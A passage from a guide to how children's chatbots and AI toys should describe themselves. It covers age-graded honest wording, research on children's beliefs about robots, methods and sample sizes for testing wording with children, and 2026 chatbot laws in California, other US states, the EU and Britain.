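| 13–17 | "You don't owe me a reply. Log off whenever you like." | Addresses obligation directly | Says nothing about why the chatbot felt like company |

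A chatbot that tells a child "I don't get lonely while you're gone" is making a claim that is easier to defend than "I don't have feelings", because nothing is running for that child between conversations. The same statement would be misleading from a toy that calls out after a silence, so the company would have to switch off that feature before having the toy say it.

If an upset teenager says the chatbot is the only one who listens, it should say something like "That sounds really hard. Who could be with you tonight?" rather than any of these lines. This reply makes no claim about the machine and turns the conversation towards a person. If there is a risk of self-harm, the chatbot should also offer a way to reach crisis support straight away.

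#### "I promise I'll never hurt you"

A chatbot can't truthfully make this promise to a child of any age. It can tell the child what to do if something goes wrong, and perhaps say something about the people responsible. The versions below are only for a child who has asked, because raising the subject unprompted could alarm them.

| Age | Wording | Gains | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | "If you don't like something I say, tell a grown-up." | Gives the child something to do | Doesn't answer the question she asked |
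| 6–8 | "The people who made me try to make me safe. If I say something scary, tell a grown-up." | Puts the responsibility on people | Gives less comfort than a promise |
| 9–12 | "I can't promise that. People test me, but I can still say harmful things. If I do, stop and show an adult." | Corrects the idea that the machine can guarantee safety | May worry an anxious child |
| 13–17 | "I can't promise that. Check advice about your health or safety with someone you trust." | Names the situations that matter most | Is easy to skip as a standard warning |

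A chatbot can truthfully say "People test me" only if the company has tested it for safety. A company that hasn't done so has a more serious problem than the chatbot's wording. For the youngest children, a parent should answer instead, since a parent can give real comfort and is there to act.

#### "I'm a computer program and I don't have feelings"

| Age | Wording | Gains | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
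| 3–5 | "I'm a talking toy. I'm not a person." | Is short and certainly true | Leaves room for a toy that can be sad |
| 6–8 | "I'm a computer program. I don't get hungry, and I don't miss you at night." | Replaces an abstract denial with examples | Doesn't cover every feeling |
| 9–12 | "I'm an AI. I can write 'I'm happy', but that doesn't mean I feel happy." | Helps with every later claim of feeling | Asks the child to separate words from feelings |
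| 13–17 | "I'm an AI. I learned to write about feelings from people, and there's no good evidence that I have any." | Matches the state of the science | Leaves open a possibility that a lonely user may seize on |

The 2020 experiment supports naming specific capacities, which worked with children aged 8 and 9 when an adult did it repeatedly. Six-year-olds may need the same help. A company could print two or three facts about the chatbot's capacities on a card for parents, so that children hear the explanation from someone they already trust.

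"No good evidence" is a better answer for teenagers than the flat denial, because they can look the question up and will find experts who disagree. If the chatbot has overstated its case, they will then have a reason to doubt its other warnings. Some people will still want the flat denial, because "no good evidence" sounds like a loophole.

#### "AI like me can make mistakes that hurt people"

| Age | Wording | Gains | Loses |
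|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | "I get things wrong sometimes. Let's ask a grown-up." | Avoids sounding like a threat | Doesn't mention danger |
| 6–8 | "I can get things wrong. Ask a grown-up before you climb, taste or touch something I talk about." | Turns a vague risk into a rule | Covers only the dangers it names |
| 9–12 | "I can be wrong about safety as well as homework. Ask an adult before you try anything risky." | Widens what the child thinks of as a mistake | Relies on the child to recognise a risk |
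| 13–17 | "I can sound sure and still give advice that hurts you. Check anything serious with someone who knows." | Warns that confidence proves little | May not change what they do at midnight |

The version for 3- to 5-year-olds deliberately omits part of the truth, because a child who catches only "me" and "hurt" in a true sentence learns something false. Parents should get the full warning. A four-year-old can't be responsible for spotting a toy's dangerous advice, however well the company words the warning, so a toy that might suggest jumping off a roof isn't ready for children that age.

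## Testing the wording with children

Suppose a company has changed its toy fox's goodbye from "I'd be sad if you left" to "Bye! I don't get lonely while you're gone." To test the change, someone asks a six-year-old who has played with the fox whether it has feelings, and she says yes. She may believe it, she may be talking about the fox as a character in a game, or she may think that talking machines have their own kind of feelings. She may also have said yes because a friendly adult asked.

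### Three ways to mean "yes"

When a child says that a robot has feelings, the simplest reading is that she believes it. Severson and Carlson (2010), in *Behaving as or behaving as if?*, review research in which 3-year-olds already knew that people and animals can have feelings and objects can't. A child who says this about a robot is therefore making an exception for it, which suggests that something about the robot has convinced her.

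Sherry Turkle, an MIT psychologist who has studied children and computers for decades, thinks chatbots are further blurring the line between people and machines. *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn* (Kitson, 2026), an AFP report from October 2026, quotes her warning that AI use affects "basic childhood processes of distinguishing people from inanimate objects". It also reports that some parents told researchers their children firmly believed somebody was in the device, but doesn't give a number. When a child who believes this answers "yes" to a question about the fox, the answer is about the person inside, so a tester needs to ask how the fox works before asking what it feels.

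Or the child may be pretending, or doing something close to it. *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023), published with 29 replies, is the fullest defence of Herbert Clark's idea that people treat robots as characters. Clark and Fischer argue that a social robot depicts somebody, as a puppet or a statue does, and that people can think about it in three ways. They can think of the toy fox as a lump of plush with a speaker and a battery, as a prop that looks and sounds like a fox, or as the character it stands for, perhaps a fox who lives in a wood and likes stories. A child can say "the fox is sad" about the character and "the fox needs charging" about the plush without contradicting herself.

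Clark and Fischer use this to reinterpret the closet study, in which 60% of the children said the robot Robovie had feelings. By their count, 89% also said a person could sell it, so at least 49% said both. In their view, these children were thinking of the character when they answered about feelings and of the machine when they answered about selling. The 89% may be a little high, because Kahn and colleagues report only that 11% said nobody could sell Robovie, and some of the rest may have been undecided.

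On this account, a child can also be upset without being deceived, as people can be when they watch a sad film. Crying when the fox says goodbye would therefore not prove that she believes the fox is sad.

In their reply, the psychologists Ori Friedman and Arber Tasimi point out that people also buy and sell dogs, and owners pay for the damage their dogs do, but nobody thinks a dog is a depiction. Children may likewise think a robot is a real agent with fewer abilities and weaker rights than a person. If so, the answers about selling are as consistent with literal belief as with pretence.

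Age is a bigger problem for Clark and Fischer. Children use dolls as pretend characters by about 2, but they don't sort fictional worlds as adults do until 7 or later, and Clark and Fischer accept that nobody knows what children understand about robots at each age. In another reply, Goldman, Baumann and Poulin-Dubois describe a task in which children chose what belonged inside a humanoid robot. Five-year-olds chose mechanical parts, such as gears, while 3-year-olds chose biological parts, such as a heart, as often as mechanical ones. A child who isn't sure whether a robot has a heart is very unlikely to be treating it as a pretend character, like a puppet.

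Severson and Carlson raise a different objection. In pretend play, the child decides who the teddy bear is and what it wants, but a robot's personality is already built in. This is a good reason to doubt that children pretend with robots the way they do with teddy bears. It is a weaker objection to Clark and Fischer, because people watching a play don't invent the characters either.

The remaining view is that children put talking machines in a new category, between person and thing. In *The Second Self* (1984), Turkle described children arguing about whether early computer toys were alive. The children talked less about whether the toys moved than about whether the toys knew things or could cheat, and some settled on "sort of alive". Many of the children who met Robovie nearly thirty years later wouldn't say whether it was living. The psychologists Lauren Girouard-Hallam and Judith Danovitch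 see the same mixture in 6- to 10-year-olds' answers about a voice assistant. The children said it was intelligent and could be a friend, but also that it couldn't breathe and wasn't alive.

Tom Ziemke and Sam Thellman, who have reviewed 155 studies of how people attribute minds to robots, don't think explaining this requires a new category. People can attribute some traits to a machine and not others. A child who says "half living" may also just be struggling with a question that offers two answers, neither of which fits. Before accepting a new category, Severson and Carlson want evidence that the mixed answers are sincere, that they persist as children get older, and that children who grow up with more sophisticated machines give them more often. Collecting this evidence would take years.

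The readings matter to a company because children who hold different ones are likely to respond differently to the same sentence. If the six-year-old believes the fox is lonely, "I don't get lonely while you're gone" tells her something new and may be a relief. If she is pretending, she already knows this, and the sentence only interrupts her game. If she thinks the fox is a new kind of thing, "I'm a computer program" won't tell her whether it gets lonely, because she may think some programs do.

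### Behaviour that separates the readings

People usually hold back when they pretend. Friedman and Tasimi note that children who pretend to eat plastic fruit don't bite it. A tester can therefore ask a child to give something up for the fox and see whether she holds back. For example, the tester might tell a child with five stickers that each one she gives up will get the fox ten minutes of company after she leaves. If she gives up stickers and says it is for the fox's sake, that is some evidence of belief. If she keeps them, she may be pretending, or she may think the fox is real but care more about the stickers.

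Leisten, Heyselaar and colleagues (2025), in *Children's Reciprocity and Relationship Formation With a Robot Across Age*, had 147 children aged 5 to 12 make real choices in an ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide something and the other accepts or refuses, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The children took turns in both roles with a robot and with another child, and they returned fair or unfair treatment to the robot in much the same way as to the child. This doesn't show that they thought the robot had feelings, since tit for tat is a sensible way to play against anything that responds to it. To test whether children believe a machine can be sad, researchers need to see whether they will give something up when doing so makes sense only if the machine can be sad.

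*Children's Understanding of Robots* (Barker, Severson and Lindner, 2018), a poster from a student research conference, describes how 90 children aged 5, 7 and 9 played for up to five minutes each with a robot dinosaur and a stuffed puppet. The children spent 39% of their time with the puppet making it move or act, but only 7% of their time with the robot doing the same. They spent 23% of their time with the robot trying to get it to respond. Barker and colleagues conclude that the children weren't simply pretending with the robot. But the robot moved by itself, so the children had no need to move it, and someone can sit still through a puppet show and know that it is pretend.

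Whether a child is surprised may be more revealing. After the game, an adult can type "I'm lonely" on a tablet and let the child hear the fox say it. A child who believed the fox was lonely should be surprised, and may change her mind, while one who was pretending should find it ordinary or want a turn.

The tester can also ask for an explanation after the game, when the fox is in another room. Severson and Carlson suggest asking children to sort robots, people and dolls into "pretend", "real" or "both". Explanations have limits, though, because people may not be able to report accurately how they think about a robot, as Rueben (2023) warns in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*. A six-year-old also has less practice at this than an adult.

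| What the tester does | If she believes it | If she is pretending | If it is a new category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers company for the fox at the cost of stickers | Pays | Keeps them, or pays one as part of the game | Pays, but less than for a child |
| Makes the fox say "I'm lonely" from a tablet | Is surprised | Isn't surprised | May drop this feeling and keep others |
| Asks her to sort the fox afterwards | "Real" | "Pretend" | "Both", or asks for another pile |

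These predictions are reasonable guesses, and one child may fit different columns on different days. Clark and Fischer describe a woman who raised her glass to a robot that said "Cheers!" and then, a moment later, talked to her friends as if the robot weren't there.

### Running the comparison

#### Choosing what to compare

A test of wording should compare at least two versions. To find out whether children learn anything from the fox's new goodbye, the company should compare "Bye! I don't get lonely while you're gone" with an equally long line on another subject, such as "Bye! There might be ducks at the park." The Amsterdam experiment on what robots lack is a good model. Van Straten and colleagues wrote 512 words of explanation for one group and 514 words of unrelated facts for the other, and matched the length of each part to within five characters. Without matched lengths, children might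 respond to how long an adult talked instead of to what she said.

To learn whether the new line is better than the old one, the company also needs a group of children who hear the old one. For "I'd be sad if you left", the company would have to deliberately say something to young children that may make them feel guilty. A gentler method is to show children a film of the fox saying the line to another child and ask what that child should do next. This measures how children understand the line, but not how they feel when the fox says it to them.

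Cooperman (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy*, quotes Turkle's objection to chatbots: "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception." Whether or not she is right, the company could also test how the word "I" affects children. One group could hear "I don't get lonely" and another "This toy doesn't get lonely", to see whether the second group is less inclined to think the toy has a mind.

Researchers should randomly assign children to hear one line or the other, separately within each age band. If teachers choose, or if each class hears a different line, any difference in the answers may come from the children or the teacher. The interviewer shouldn't know which line a child heard. The interview should end with a check that the child heard the line, as van Straten and colleagues did with six questions about what the experimenter had talked about.

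#### Asking without inviting a "yes"

In 2003 the psychologists Heather Fritzley and Kang Lee reported that 2-year-olds tended to say yes to almost any yes-or-no question. Four- and 5-year-olds showed no such bias on questions they understood, but tended to say no to ones they didn't. A 2-year-old's "yes" therefore proves very little, and a 5-year-old who says no to "Does the fox have emotions?" may just not know the word "emotions".

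Politeness affects older children too. Robovie complimented each child on their orange shoes, although the shoes weren't orange. All the children remembered this later, but 58% hadn't corrected the robot, and more than a third of those said they had wanted to be polite or had found the moment awkward. A tester should therefore ask about the fox when it is out of earshot. It also helps to offer two answers that sound equally acceptable, and to swap their order for half the children.

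| A question that invites a poor answer | A better one |
|---|---|
| "Does the fox get sad?" | "Some children think the fox gets sad. Some think it doesn't feel anything. What do you think?" |
| "Did you understand what it said?" | "What did the fox mean when it said that?" |
| "Is it safe to do what the fox says?" | "The fox says to climb on the shed. What would you do first?" |

Kahn and colleagues used a harder version of this when they asked about Robovie's hidden operator. They told children that another child had thought a person was controlling the robot, and asked whether that child was right. A child who just wanted to agree would have said yes, so the many who said no probably meant it.

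Practice questions help children learn to use a scale. Van Straten and colleagues started with statements such as "I like candy" and "I like Brussel's sprouts", which give most children a reason to use both ends of the scale. Their scale showed five bars of increasing height instead of smiley faces, because a child may choose the happy face to be nice.

The tester should also ask the same questions about something else for comparison. In *How do young children deal with hybrids of living and non-living things* (2011), Saylor, Somanader and colleagues asked 3- and 4-year-olds about humanoid robots, a girl and a camera. If 70% of children say that the fox can be sad and 40% say the same of a camera, the fox itself accounts for at most 30 of those 70 percentage points. It also helps to ask a question that the wording shouldn't affect. Van Straten and colleagues asked whether the robot was more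 like a human or an animal, and the two groups gave similar answers.

#### Finding out what the child understood

"What did it mean?" is probably the most useful question in the test because it can reveal misreadings that nobody thought to ask about. For example, a 4-year-old who hears "AI like me can make mistakes that hurt people" might answer "It's going to hurt me", which a rating scale would not catch. Shy children may find it easier to explain the sentence to a puppet that "wasn't listening".

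Two people should then sort the answers into types without knowing which line each child heard, and check how often they agree. In the closet study, a second person re-sorted the interviews of 24 of the 90 children. Agreement was 0.84 for the children's judgments and 0.76 for their reasons, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The company should decide before the test what counts as a pass. It might require that four in five children give an acceptable meaning and that none give a frightening one. Even if none of 46 children finds a sentence frightening, about 6% of all children who own the toy could still find it so, which would be about 6,000 children if 100,000 own it.

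Testers should record what children do as well as what they say. More than half of the children in the closet study said it was wrong to put Robovie away, but almost none of them spoke up at the time. To test a goodbye, the tester can time how long a child takes to put the fox down, and note whether she apologises to it or goes back. To test a warning, the tester can have the fox suggest something that is actually harmless and see whether the child asks an adult before trying it.

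Someone should ask the children again a week or two later what the fox meant. Van Straten and colleagues questioned children straight after they had met the robot, when the experimenter's words were fresh. After ten evenings with a fox that giggles and remembers her name, a child may have forgotten one sentence about loneliness.

#### Consent and telling children afterwards

The tester should get parents' written consent, ask children for their agreement in words they understand, and remind them during the session that they can stop. The Amsterdam researchers did this, and after everyone had taken part they told the whole class that different children had heard different things. They also explained what the robot could not do and showed how its program worked.

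If a child hears during a test that a toy will be sad without her, the tester should explain the same day that the toy isn't lonely, so she doesn't go home believing it. Waiting until the end of the study would stop children from telling classmates what the test is about, but correcting the false belief matters more. The explanation should also be true of a chatbot, so the tester shouldn't say that someone wrote all its answers in advance.

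### Scales and their limits

Researchers have developed a few short questionnaires for children. *Closeness, trust, and perceived social support in child-robot relationship formation* (van Straten, Kühne and colleagues, 2020) tested three of them with 87 Dutch children aged 7 to 11 who had met a Nao robot. The others in this table measure how human a machine seems, and van Straten and colleagues adapted them for their experiment on what robots lack.

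| Scale | Statements | What it measures | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 5, such as "Nao is a friend" | Feeling of connection | Says nothing about whether the friendship is good for the child |
| Trust | 4, beginning "I feel that" | Honesty and goodwill | Leaves out trust in knowledge |
| Perceived social support | 4, such as "If I were in trouble, I could count on Nao" | Expected help | Asks about imagined situations |
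| Child form of the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire | 4, adapted | Thinking, choosing and feeling | Can repeat the wording under test |
| Godspeed, adapted for children | 4 | Being like a person | Children's answers to the four fit together only moderately well |

The first three contain no negative statements, because young children find it hard to disagree with a statement that contains "not". As a result, a child who agrees with everything gets the highest score for closeness, trust and support. The tester can estimate how much this affects the scores by asking the same questions about a camera or a teddy bear.

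Many children also score near the top. In the Amsterdam experiment, children who heard only unrelated facts gave the robot 4.33 out of 5 for trust, which leaves little room to detect a wording that raises trust too far. None of the three relationship scales covers children under 7 or teenagers. All three would also need new checks for a chatbot, because "I feel comfortable around Nao" means something different when there is no robot in the room, even if "Nao" is changed to "the fox".

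### How many children?

Researchers often report the size of an effect as partial eta squared (η²). With two groups, this is the share of the variation in children's scores that is associated with their group. For planning, *d* is easier to use. It is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The conversion is *d* = 2√(η² ÷ (1 − η²)).

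A company needs about 46 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on trust as large as the one in the Amsterdam experiment, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. Partial eta squared for trust in that experiment was .08, so *d* = 2√(.08 ÷ .92), or about 0.59. The number of children per group is roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² + 1, where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. This works out to 15.7 ÷ 0.35 + 1.

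For closeness, partial eta squared was .01, so *d* was about 0.20. Detecting an effect a third as large would require roughly nine times as many children.

| Effect to detect | *d* | Children per group | Two groups | Two groups in each of four age bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the one on trust (.08) | 0.59 | 46 | 92 | 368 |
| As small as the one on closeness (.01) | 0.20 | 390 | 780 | 3,120 |

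The Amsterdam researchers designed the experiment to detect a *d* of 0.5, which needs 128 children, and ended up with 144. Closeness was 0.14 points lower among the children who heard what the robot lacked, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of about 0.10 points to a fall of about 0.38, or a *d* of 0.52, which is not much smaller than the effect on trust. If the true *d* was 0.20, an experiment with 72 children per group had only about a 22% chance of detecting it. The experiment therefore rules out a very large loss of closeness but not a small one, and a company shouldn't cite it as proof that honest wording doesn't reduce closeness.

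Forty-six per group is also optimistic. The true *d* for trust could be as low as 0.25, which would require about 250 children per group. In that experiment an adult explained the robot's limits repeatedly, while the fox says only one sentence at bedtime, so its effect may be smaller. Some children will also drop out. The researchers excluded 14 of the 158 children they tested, and studies with 4-year-olds can lose far more.

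Reliably detecting an effect in all four age bands takes more than four times as many children as detecting it in one. With an 80% chance of detecting a real effect in each band, the chance of detecting it in all four is only 41%. Raising that to 80% takes about 74 children per group, or 592 altogether. If the wording has no effect at any age, four separate tests have a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive.

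Showing that a wording works better at one age than another is even harder. If the effect is 0.59 at age 8 and half that at age 5, the company needs about 360 children in each of four groups to detect the difference. A result that is significant for 8-year-olds but not for 5-year-olds doesn't show that the wording's effect differs between the two ages.

Few companies will recruit 3,000 children to test a goodbye line, but they need fewer if each child hears both lines, each from a different character, in random order. If children's two scores are moderately correlated (*r* = 0.5), about 200 children are enough to detect a *d* of 0.20. However, children may notice the contrast and work out what the test is about. A company with a small budget would probably do better to test the youngest children who will use the product and look for serious misreadings by asking "What did it mean?", since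 this takes far fewer children than detecting a small change in closeness.

### When a good result doesn't carry over

Children in the Amsterdam experiment and the closet study met the robot only once and briefly, and the excitement of a new toy can hide how a sentence affects them. A child may feel close to almost anything that dances for her for a few minutes. After two months she may be bored with the robot or depend on it, and the same goodbye could then affect her quite differently. Finding this out requires a test that follows children at home.

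Most of the experiments also used robots, so their results may overstate or understate the effect of a chatbot's claims. Van Straten and colleagues cite research in which physically present robots were more persuasive than the same robots on a screen, and people treated them more like humans. This suggests that results with robots overstate the effect a text chatbot would have. But the robots in the experiments followed short scripts, and often a hidden person chose their lines. A chatbot can respond to whatever a child says, remember earlier conversations and talk to the child alone late at night, all of which could make its claims more convincing.

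Percentages from earlier studies are the least safe findings to apply to a new product. The share of 9-year-olds who said Robovie had feelings is a very poor guide to how many will say the same of a company's homework helper. Comparisons between wordings are somewhat safer, such as the finding that naming what a machine lacks has more effect than explaining how it works. Findings about which words children understand may be safer still, because whether a 5-year-old understands "promise" depends mainly on the child. Even these need checking, since a child may hold a person, but not a machine, to a promise.

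The published replies to Clark and Fischer show how easy it is to overinterpret evidence. Children learn the alphabet from puppets on television, so learning from a machine doesn't show what a child thinks it is, let alone whether she would believe it when it says it is sad. Yet *Social robots as social learning partners* (2023) argues that because children learn from robots selectively, as they do from people, they don't see robots as interactive toys.

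Samples are often narrow. In the closet study, 73 of the 86 children who gave their ethnicity were white, and all came from a list of families kept by one university. The Amsterdam researchers left three autistic children out of their main analysis, although including them made no difference to the results. A company's users will include autistic children, so its tests should include enough of them to learn something. The researchers also excluded nine children who had taken a philosophy course about robots the week before. Testing in a school that has just taught a unit on AI would have the same problem, because the children there might understand a sentence that would confuse others.

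The problem most specific to chatbots is that their wording can change after the test. While a scripted robot keeps saying the same thing, a company may replace a chatbot's model several times within a year, and a new model may phrase its goodbye differently under the same instructions. The simplest protection is to store the tested sentences as fixed text and have the product use them word for word.

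Children can ask the same thing in many ways, so after each update the company should put a large set of questions to the new version, including "will u miss me", the same question from a child who is crying, and the same question an hour into a conversation. If none of 300 replies contains a claim to be sad, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, so a popular product should be tested with thousands. If the product starts making a different claim about itself, the earlier results no longer apply, and the company has to test the wording with children again.

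## What laws and company rules require

On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on chatbots. One bans companion chatbots from toys for four years. From January 2027, companies cannot sell these toys in the state, even if the chatbot's lines are honest and have been carefully tested with children. The other law lists things a chatbot must not tell a child about itself. Most other rules on how chatbots describe themselves to minors require much less, often only that users know they are talking to an AI.

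### California's first companion chatbot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" in ordinary language, can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several conversations. The definition depends on what the system can do, so a company can't avoid the law just by marketing its chatbot as a homework helper. In *Adam's Law* (2026), Eichen and Leong expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) warns that such laws may cover more systems than companies expect.

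SB 243 exempts customer-service bots, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and some voice assistants. A smart speaker is exempt only if it doesn't sustain a relationship with the user or produce replies likely to stir the user's emotions. A speaker that starts saying "I'd be sad if you left" could therefore lose its exemption.

The company that offers the chatbot, which the law calls the operator, has three duties that bear on what the chatbot is:

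1. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, the operator must give clear notice that it isn't.
2. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to AI. At least every three hours, it must also remind them to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.
3. The operator must tell all users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

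The first duty does little for a young child. A reasonable adult can see that a plush fox isn't a person, so the operator doesn't have to give notice, even if the child thinks somebody is talking from inside the toy. The second duty helps only when the operator knows the child's age, and a child who talks to the fox for twenty minutes at bedtime won't hear the three-hour reminder. None of the duties stops the chatbot from claiming to have feelings.

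Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

### Adam's Law

The second California law matches the evidence on children much more closely. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the full text. From 1 July 2027, operators that admit users under 18 must take "reasonable measures" to prevent a long list of companion chatbot behaviors. The table lists those concerning the chatbot's account of itself or its relationship with the child, with invented examples.

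| What the operator must try to prevent | Example |
|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human | "I'd be sad if you left" |
| Discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often | "Don't go yet!" |
| Claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship | "Nobody knows you like I do" |
| Encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support | "You only need me when you're upset" |
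| Expressing or simulating romantic interest | "I dream about you" |
| Asking for money to keep the relationship going | "I'll forget you unless you pay" |

The list covers feelings thoroughly but doesn't mention wants or promises. A toy could say "I want to help you" without clearly breaking this law, even to a 5-year-old who hears it as a guarantee. The law also makes no explicit exception for stories. A chatbot that plays a sad dragon probably isn't claiming that it can be sad itself, but a chatbot that never drops the character would be harder to defend.

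Because the law requires "reasonable measures," a single bad reply doesn't automatically break it. A company would have to show what it did to prevent bad replies, for example that it tested each new version of the model on thousands of questions from children.

Operators must also tell children that they are talking to AI, repeat this periodically during long conversations, and use language and a format suited to a child. The law lets operators choose the wording. Because the law defines a child as anyone under 18, an operator with users of all ages will need several versions of the notice.

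The age information an operator receives may not be detailed enough for it to choose wording suited to a child's age. Under Adam's Law, an operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong write that age checks for apps will mostly rely on a signal from the phone's operating system or app store, which sorts users into under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and adults. This puts a 4-year-old and a 12-year-old in the same group, although one may hear a threat in a sentence that the other takes as a comment about homework. The operator would have to ask a parent for the child's age or write for the youngest likely user.

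Several default settings could matter as much as the wording. Unless a parent changes them, the chatbot can't use earlier conversations in later ones or send push notifications, a session can last no more than an hour, and a child can chat for no more than two hours a day. The limit on memory is looser for users aged 16 and over. Turning memory off removes one thing that can make a toy seem like a family friend, though the law still lets the chatbot store what it needs to identify the child and keep their preferences.

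By 1 January 2028, and every two years after that, operators must test their design with representative groups of children and parents. The test has to show that people can find and use the safety features. It doesn't have to show that a child understood what the chatbot said about itself, but operators could ask children "What did it mean?" in the same sessions at little extra cost.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million. Families can also sue, but only for actual harm, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. The slight guilt a child feels each time she puts the fox down probably wouldn't qualify.

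Adam's Law is the only US law that requires companion chatbot operators both to assess risks to children and to undergo independent child safety audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The first audits of existing products are due by January 2029, and companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Many toy makers and small companion services will qualify for this exemption.

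Adam's Law removes SB 243's duties towards known minors on 1 January 2027, but its own duties don't begin until 1 July. This seems to leave a six-month gap in which, on a literal reading, California will require a chatbot to tell a 10-year-old that it is AI only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is human. It would be sensible for companies to keep their existing notices during that time.

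### The ban on talking toys

Until 1 January 2031, the other law, *SB 867* (GovBuddy, 2026), bans making or selling toys that include a companion chatbot in California. It defines a toy as any physical product designed, marketed or made for play by children under 16. It bans possession only for people who intend to sell the toys, so families can keep the ones they own.

The ban depends on SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so a toy that answers questions about dinosaurs but can't sustain a relationship across conversations may still be legal. A company might remove a toy's memory so it can keep selling it. A child could still feel close to the toy, because this can happen within a few minutes and the child will remember the toy between conversations.

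### Other American states

Twelve states, including California, had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to AI. The laws in California, New York and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

| State | Rules on what the chatbot says about itself | AI reminders |
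|---|---|---|
| Washington | No claim to be human, to a user of any age; no false claim to be sentient, to a minor | Hourly for minors |
| Oregon | No false claim to be human or sentient, and no simulated distress when a minor wants to leave | Every three hours for minors |
| Colorado | Reasonable measures against replies to minors that simulate emotional dependence | Every three hours for everyone |
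| New York | Notice that it is AI at the start of each session | Every three hours for everyone |

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives the intervals, and Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* gives the details for New York. The Washington and Oregon laws take effect on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, 2026).

Oregon's rule comes closest to explicitly banning one of the five example sentences. When a minor indicates they want to stop talking, the chatbot must not produce a message that "simulates emotional distress", according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). This fits the evidence well, because a young child who hears "I'd be sad if you left" may think she has to stay. Because the rule covers simulated distress, the state does not have to prove what the chatbot feels.

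The bans on false claims of sentience may be harder to enforce. Scientists disagree about whether a machine could have feelings, so a company could argue that nobody has shown its chatbot's claim to be false. California avoids this argument by barring the claim whether or not it is true.

The states also differ in when they protect minors. Washington's rules for minors apply only if the operator knows the user's age, while Oregon's also apply if the operator has reason to believe the user is a minor. A company that avoids asking about age would therefore escape Washington's rules more easily than Oregon's.

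Eichen notes in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* that Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any publicly available AI service that mainly simulates human conversation, not only companion chatbots. He adds that the organisation offering the chatbot is responsible for it, whoever built the underlying model. So a toy maker that rents a language model from a large AI company is responsible for what the toy says.

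Connecticut is stricter. It forbids a company from offering minors a companion chatbot if the company can reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Almost any language model is capable of a bad reply in some conversation, so this could work much like a ban, depending on how courts interpret "capable".

In August 2026 Colorado's attorney general proposed rules for judging whether a company has taken reasonable measures. The factors include how effective the available safeguards are and whether the company tested its product, monitored it, fixed problems and kept records. If other states copy these rules, carefully testing wording with children could provide useful legal evidence as well as being good practice.

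#### Congress and the White House

Federal requirements are still unsettled. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbots state regularly that they aren't human. Tobey and colleagues reported in September 2026 that Congress was considering several chatbot proposals. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at curbing state regulation of AI. The ABA Journal reports that the order set up a Justice Department task force to litigate over such regulation. The order also called for a national law that would override many state AI laws but not child safety laws, so the rules described here seem less likely than most to be overridden.

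### Europe, Britain, Australia and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design any AI system meant to interact directly with people so that it clearly tells them it is AI, no later than the first interaction. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, including the deadline for some companies to mark AI-generated content, but not this duty.

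Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general chatbots and AI toys alike to tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. As with SB 243, a toy company might argue that nobody mistakes a plush fox for a human. That argument is weaker for a product sold to 5-year-olds, because under the Act's preamble, providers should take account of age and disability when a system is meant for vulnerable groups. Article 50 requires only this disclosure, so a toy that has told a child it is an AI can still say that it misses her.

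Another part of the Act bans AI systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This could apply to a chatbot that pressures a distressed child to stay away from other people. A chatbot that makes a child feel guilty at bedtime on one occasion is unlikely to meet the threshold.

Britain has no equivalent rule on what a chatbot says about itself. The Online Safety Act mainly concerns illegal content and content harmful to children. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. Many talking toys probably meet all three conditions, but a general chatbot that searches the web doesn't.

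British enforcement, like the Act, has focused on content. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi Ltd, which runs an AI character service with between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in Britain. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) explains that the case concerns the age checks required of sites that allow pornography. In November Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy*, a discussion paper on how people use AI companions and what that could mean for online safety. The paper creates no duties, but Ofcom is supporting the government as it considers changing the law.

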